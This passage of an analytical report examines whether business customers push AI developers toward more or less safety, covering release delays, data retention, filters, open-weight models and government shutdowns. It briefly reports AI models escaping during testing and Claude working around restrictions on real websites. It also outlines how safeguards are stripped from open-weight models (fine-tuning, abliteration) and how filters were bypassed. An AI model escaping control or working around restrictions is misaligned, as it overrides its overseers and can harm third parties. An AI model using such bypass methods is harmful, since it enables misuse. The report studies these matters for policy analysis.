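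Delayed releases have a similar problem. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after months of safety work. Anthropic has kept its Mythos models from most buyers since April 2026. Axios's *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 was still limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, while Fable 5.1 went on general sale.

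Anthropic's fear of misuse explains the limits on Mythos's release better than pressure from the model's early users, who had no known say in the timing. Government may also cause delays. PYMNTS reports that under the June 2026 executive order, developers can choose to give officials up to 30 days with a powerful model before its wider release. Anthropic's sales suggest that most customers want new models quickly.

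Anthropic has also refused a demand from one very large customer, the U.S. government. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company wouldn't let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump announced that he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic kept limits that this customer wanted removed, so customer demand probably doesn't explain them.

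### Does safety sell?

Anthropic's executives have argued that customer demand changes developers' safety practices. At a WIRED event in December 2025, the company's president, Daniela Amodei, said that customers don't ask for a less safe product and that the market would reward safer AI. She compared publishing a model's failures to a carmaker publishing crash tests. The comparison works well for false answers and data leaks, which can hurt the buyer much as a bad car hurts its driver, but less well for misuse by someone else's customers.

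Nolan reports that Anthropic, in its securities filing, warned investors about catastrophic and existential risks and acknowledged that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques. It also warned that the dispute with the government could lead customers to delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts. If that happened, its stand on principle might lose it sales.

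Mowshowitz thinks the filing also plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He reads it to mean that Anthropic won't slow down on its own because it thinks the whole industry would have to slow down together. If customers paid a large enough premium for a slower, more careful developer, Anthropic would have less need to wait for its competitors to slow down.

You can't tell from sales figures whether safety attracts customers. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and xAI largely to its early focus on businesses. Those businesses may have trusted its safety work, or Anthropic may have built better coding tools and hired more salespeople. To tell the difference, you'd need to know which model customers chose when one was safer and another was more capable.

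The most encouraging survey result comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm with a stake in Anthropic. In autumn 2024, it asked 600 U.S. technology decision-makers why organisations moved to a new language model. "Security and safety" came first at 46%, followed by price at 44%, performance at 42% and new abilities at 41%.

Those differences are too small to support a clear ranking. The question also combined security with safety, so a bank worried about leaked account details would have chosen the same answer as a bank worried about biological weapons. A better survey would separate the two and ask how much performance a buyer would give up for each.

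Menlo's mid-2025 survey of 150 technical decision-makers was less encouraging. Only 11% had switched suppliers in the previous year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier, and Menlo concluded that performance drove most choices. Both surveys are old for a fast-moving market, and Menlo has an interest in how buyers see Anthropic.

The requests for proposals that Habib read are more specific about buyers' questions. In one, the buyer asked whether a supplier anonymises and encrypts sensitive data. In others, buyers asked how the supplier tests for bias, how it responds to outages and what roles people play in monitoring its systems. Habib picked these examples from her own customers' documents, so they can't show how common each question was. Her broader list of concerns includes misuse, but all four examples are about product safety or how the buyer manages its own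 systems.

Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* lists reliability, security and business value as the main challenges to adopting AI. That fits the requests Habib describes, though it is an analyst's judgment rather than a count of purchases.

### Do customers leave after an incident?

If buyers cared a great deal about wide-scale risk, a developer should lose some business after a serious incident. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped during testing in the summer of 2026, and these incidents were serious enough to test that prediction. *The AI safety crunch and how enterprises should deal with it*, which TechTarget published that September, names no customer that left. Lauren Kornutick, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, instead advised companies to add their own protections and to require independent assessments when they buy from outside suppliers.

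Kornutick also suggested that buyers ask whether they need frontier models for all their uses of AI. A bank that followed this advice might move simple tasks to a smaller model without cancelling its contract. That would reduce the developer's revenue a little, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether the bank was worried about safety or just saving money.

OpenAI's business sales continued to grow after the escapes, so customers did not leave en masse, though fast growth can hide the loss of individual customers. Customers might have stayed because Anthropic had a similar problem, which left them with fewer alternatives.

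In July 2025, xAI's chatbot, Grok, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Less than a week later, the U.S. Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The department had probably chosen the companies before the incident, so the announcement is weak evidence about how buyers react to such failures, but the department didn't publicly withdraw xAI's award.

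On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that during testing and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by U.S. government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic announced in the same disclosure that it had suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, so it made that change before customers could respond publicly.

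It is too early to tell whether any customers left because of the October disclosure. Anthropic's published revenue figures end on September 30, and figures for the full fourth quarter can't come out before 2027. Changes to contracts would be harder to see, because most contracts are confidential. A bank could have demanded notice of similar incidents, or limited what its Claude agents can do online, without saying so publicly.

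Even the fourth-quarter figures might not show whether customers left over safety. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that 11,900 customers spend more than $100,000. If 200 of them each spent $150,000 a year and all left over safety, Anthropic would lose $7.5 million a quarter, about 0.04% of its third-quarter revenue.

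## When do buyers' demands make AI less safe?

Buyers can also push developers towards weaker safeguards. Besides supporting delays to AI laws, they ask for fewer refusals, confidentiality, uninterrupted service and cheap models that they can adapt. Each request makes sense for the buyer, but each can make it harder to block, notice or stop dangerous uses of a model.

### Cheap models that anyone can change

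The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A company can download them, train the model further on its own data and run it on its own servers. On November 20, the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) published a report in which their Republican chairmen warned that American companies could come to depend on Chinese open-weight models.

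Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One handles about 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls (Constantin, 2026, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*). DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere, an integrator, built the main model in its Cursor coding tool on Kimi K2.5, from China's Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an outside developer discovered it.

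These companies had good reasons. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, preferred Qwen to ChatGPT for customer service because it was "fast and cheap," The Wire China (2025) reported. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the best American open-weight model ranked tenth, behind six Chinese ones, in the latest independent ranking the committees consulted. A company that runs its own copy of an open-weight model also doesn't have to send customers' messages to the model's developer.

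The chairmen raise several concerns, and only some of them depend on the model being Chinese.

| Concern | Evidence | Specific to Chinese models? |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' data could reach China | The committees accept that running a model on U.S. servers substantially reduces this risk | Depends mostly on who runs the model |
| Companies could find it hard to switch | DoorDash might need six months to replace one model, but could replace most others almost immediately | No |
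| Anyone can remove the safeguards | Cutting one model's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6% cost an estimated $4,400 | No, this is possible with any open-weight model |
| Models may write less secure code when a prompt mentions politically sensitive topics | Independent researchers found this in some Chinese models | Possibly |

The third concern matters most for wide-scale risk. Airbnb can train Qwen on its support calls because it has the weights, but a criminal with the same weights can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Another method, abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity associated with refusals and edits the weights to suppress it. The developer can't close the criminal's account or watch for misuse, because the model runs on the criminal's own machines.

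The chairmen want the United States to build competitive open-weight models of its own. That could reduce dependence on China, but criminals could strip the safeguards from an American model just as easily.

Tests of the models' safeguards as released give mixed results. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that this model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, refused most openly malicious questions about cyberattacks. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks from known software flaws, and it answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the American models did. None of the publicly available attacks CAISI tried hijacked the model when it worked as an agent, though American closed models held out longer against attacks tailored to each model.

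Other tests favour some Chinese models. In *aiXamine* (2026), four Qwen3.5 models scored about 99 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks, or attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. Claude 4.5 scored 98, GPT-5 scored 90 and Gemini 3 scored 70, but these American models date from 2025, so we can't tell from this test how Qwen compares with current ones. In *ELBench* (2026), which tests models for use in education, Chinese models scored at least 94.7% on refusal tasks and American models at most 50.4%, though some of these tasks covered region-specific subjects. On adversarial prompts, GPT-5.4 scored 100% and Claude 90%, while several Chinese models scored between 40% and 70%.

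Chinese models also differ from one another. *K2-Horizon* (2026) gave three of them the same 254 malicious tasks for agents. GLM-5.2 refused 62% outright, Kimi K3 58% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 50%. A buyer would learn more by testing the exact model it plans to use, after any customising, than by asking where the model came from.

Open-weight models are also getting better at cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as a Claude model from February. The House chairmen cite an American developer's finding that by September Zhipu's newest model had caught up with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. They also cite public reports that an attacker used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model to break into several of South Korea's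 largest banks.

Airbnb's choice probably did little to help such attackers, who could download these models anyway. Airbnb and DoorDash also told the committees that they had paid no Chinese developer. The larger effect is on the market, because when many companies choose open-weight models, closed developers lose revenue and have more reason to publish weights of their own. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), cybersecurity expert Mark Montgomery says companies will always ignore safety to save money up front. That seems too harsh on Airbnb, which at least kept its models on U.S. servers.

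Political pressure may matter more to these buyers than safety tests. Anysphere told the committees that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk," though it gave no timetable.

### Promises to keep no records

With zero data retention, a developer can still check each request as it arrives, but it can't look back for patterns.

Suppose one user in 100,000 is planning a cyberattack, and an attacker is twice as likely as an ordinary engineer to send a certain kind of request. After one such request, the chance that the user is an attacker is only about 1 in 50,000, so blocking the user would almost always be a mistake. After twenty, the chance is roughly 91%, provided that each request adds independent evidence. A developer could keep a running score for each account instead of storing the text of its requests. But if the developer learned of a new attack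 method the following week, it couldn't search past requests to identify earlier attackers or victims.

Banks and hospitals still have good reasons to want the text deleted, including protecting it from theft. Customers told Anthropic that whenever another company holds their data, they have to notify their own clients and change contracts. Some also have to follow rules about who may read certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug safety reports.

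In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic predicted that requiring 30 days of data retention for its best models would be unpopular and a risk to its business, "especially if competitors do not follow" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). About a week later, OpenAI promised to keep offering zero retention for its frontier models. Anthropic then announced the compromise that lets customers hold the records themselves.

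Under the late November terms in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the 30-day retention rule applies by default to every version of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic can keep records longer for a safety investigation or a legal duty. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* says that requests to these models fail if a customer has switched retention off without Anthropic's permission. A temporary exception lets eligible customers use the Fable models, but not the Mythos models, in their own internal applications without following the rule.

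OpenAI's planned system also keeps records on the customer's machines, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer controls. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that software would look for patterns across related requests and send OpenAI only the type and severity of a problem. OpenAI could then decide whether to act against the account, but its staff couldn't read the conversations unless the customer chose to share them. The company planned to start rolling the system out in September.

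Anthropic's temporary exception is the clearest case here of customers' wishes weakening a safeguard. Until an exempt customer moves to the new system, Anthropic can check that customer's requests individually but can't connect them over time.

The permanent system should be much better, but its alerts about possible misuse go to the customer, whose staff review them. That works well if a thief has stolen an employee's login, but badly if the customer is a front for criminals or the person reviewing alerts is the one misusing the model. An attacker could also spread the work across stolen accounts at five companies, so that each company's records contain only a fifth of the evidence. Anthropic doesn't explain in its announcement whether its software can compare records held by different customers. It would be sensible for developers to also receive the type and severity of every serious alert,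 as OpenAI plans, and to compare those across customers.

### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic refused to let the U.S. government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and this led to President Trump's ban in February 2026. The Defense Department labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" in March, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026).

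Tillipman (2026) reports in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that by June 23, Anthropic had won in court a temporary block on both the ban and the label, but litigation continued on several fronts.

The government's position has some merit, because elected officials and courts answer to the public in a way that a software supplier doesn't. It would be odd for a company to overrule them on which lawful operations the military may carry out. A commander also can't rely on a tool that might refuse an order halfway through an operation. But the law may not yet cover what AI makes possible, such as reading millions of people's messages at almost no cost. Whether a model is reliable enough to choose targets without a person is also partly a technical question, and its developer has better evidence on it than most officials do. In both cases, the people who could be harmed are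 not parties to the contract.

A bank that disliked these limits could buy from someone else, but the government could also punish the company that refused it. Tillipman points out that the government is at once the largest buyer, the rule writer and the gatekeeper to federal business. Its requirements can also reach developers that never sell to it. For example, a 2026 Department of Energy clause on "unbiased AI" binds subcontractors at every level, so a model's developer may have to comply because an integrator several contracts away works for the department.

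The ban may have changed other developers' behaviour even though a court blocked it. As Tillipman notes, they had all seen what could happen to a company that refused the government. In June, a presidential memorandum told defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of acting against the administration's AI policies. OpenAI had already agreed in April not to suspend the government's service solely for policy violations. There is no good evidence that Anthropic's treatment caused that concession, but a developer negotiating in April would certainly have known how Anthropic had been treated.

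The government can use the same power to demand more safety. Tillipman's example is a law that required federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Suppliers found it cheaper to build one accessible product than two versions, and other large buyers began asking for the same evidence of accessibility. An agency could similarly favour developers that submit models for government testing before release.

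### Filters that get in defenders' way

Security firms also want fewer refusals, because filters that block criminals' questions often block theirs too. A bank may pay a firm to attack its systems and find the weak points before criminals do, and the firm's questions to a model look almost the same as a criminal's.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that many users had complained that Fable's filters were too broad. It doesn't identify those users, so it's unclear what share of the complaints came from security firms.

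Suppose a developer receives a million security questions a day, 100 of them from criminals. A strict filter blocks 90 of the criminals' questions, but also 5% of the honest ones, or about 50,000. A looser filter blocks 60 of the criminals' questions and 1% of the honest ones, or about 10,000. Choosing the looser filter spares customers about 40,000 refusals a day but lets 30 more dangerous questions through. The developer will hear many complaints if it refuses honest questions, but it may never learn that it answered the extra ones from criminals.

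Anthropic responded by loosening the filters only for organisations it had approved. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 without some of its safeguards, and about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing by June, according to Fortune (2026). TokenKarma, a small blog, quotes Anthropic's plan for a programme that would let more cybersecurity organisations apply. Selective access seems better than one setting for everyone, because a developer can learn much more from a firm's identity than from the wording of its question. But it could favour big companies that are easy to check over independent researchers, who find many flaws. Anyone who steals an approved firm's login also gets the less restricted model, so there is good reason to require record-keeping in exchange for access.

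The U.S. government pushed in the opposite direction, restricting Fable 5 three days after its launch. Anthropic believed officials did so because they had learned of a way around the filters, and that the method was essentially to ask the model to read code and fix its flaws, which security teams do every day. The episode shows why defenders dislike strict filters and why officials distrust loose ones.

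### Shutting a model down

The government's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. It barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To make sure it complied, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. Its other models kept running.

The government cleared Mythos 5 first, for a limited group of institutions. Access to Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days (McCann, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*). In exchange, Anthropic agreed to strengthen its cyber safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government, MeriTalk reports.

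Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few companies could have built anything important on it. A similar order against a model that businesses had used for a year would do far more damage. DoorDash estimated that replacing one deeply embedded model could take up to six months, far longer than a few hours' notice would allow. The Deployer Council's worry about sudden shutdowns is reasonable, especially for a hospital or an airline, where an outage can put people in danger.

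A guarantee of uninterrupted service can keep a dangerous model running. If a developer owed large penalties for every hour of downtime, it would have a reason to wait for more proof of danger before shutting the model down. Regulators might also hesitate once hospitals and power companies depended on it. A company that insists on keeping the same version, so that its own tests stay valid, may also keep a flaw that the developer has fixed in the next one.

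How much has to stop depends on the problem.

| Problem | What has to stop | What a business can keep |
|---|---|---|
| People have found a way round the filters on one subject | Answers on that subject | Everything else, with a weaker model answering the blocked questions |
| Thieves are using stolen logins | The affected accounts | Service for everyone else, and new logins for the victims |
| The model acts against its users' instructions | Every agent that runs on it | A different model with fewer permissions, and staff who can do the work by hand |
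| Someone misuses an open-weight model | Nobody can withdraw the downloaded copies | Everything, but so do the criminals |

Fable already sends some blocked questions to a weaker model. Identity checks could also narrow a shutdown. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. Such controls might have let Anthropic keep American customers connected in June, though collecting that information would create another privacy problem.

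Contracts could promise a working service instead of a particular model. An airline's contract might let the developer withdraw any model immediately for safety reasons, without penalty, as long as it provided a substitute that the airline had already tested. If the substitute were worse, the developer would refund the difference in value. The developer would then have little financial reason to delay a withdrawal, and the airline could still rebook passengers.

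The airline would also need to practise running on the substitute. Suppose an outage costs it $2 million a day, and a practice day every three months costs $50,000. The practice costs $200,000 a year, so it pays for itself if it prevents about two and a half hours of outage a year. The airline would also learn which systems can't switch quickly, and could redesign those first or keep them off frontier models.

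Better rules for government orders would also help. Anthropic complained that the June letter contained no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Congress could let officials order an immediate shutdown that lapses after, say, seven days unless an independent technical panel confirms the danger. The panel could see classified evidence in private and tell customers only how much of the service had to stay off. Seven days might be too short to prove a complicated danger, so the panel would need the power to extend the order.

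Without some arrangement like this, sudden shutdowns could push businesses towards models that nobody can shut down. A downloaded model keeps working whatever its developer or government later decides, as IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) points out. An airline that feared another order like June's could sensibly keep an open-weight model as a backup. If many companies did this, developers would have another reason to publish the weights of powerful models. A regulator that later found a serious danger in one of those models could not recall it.
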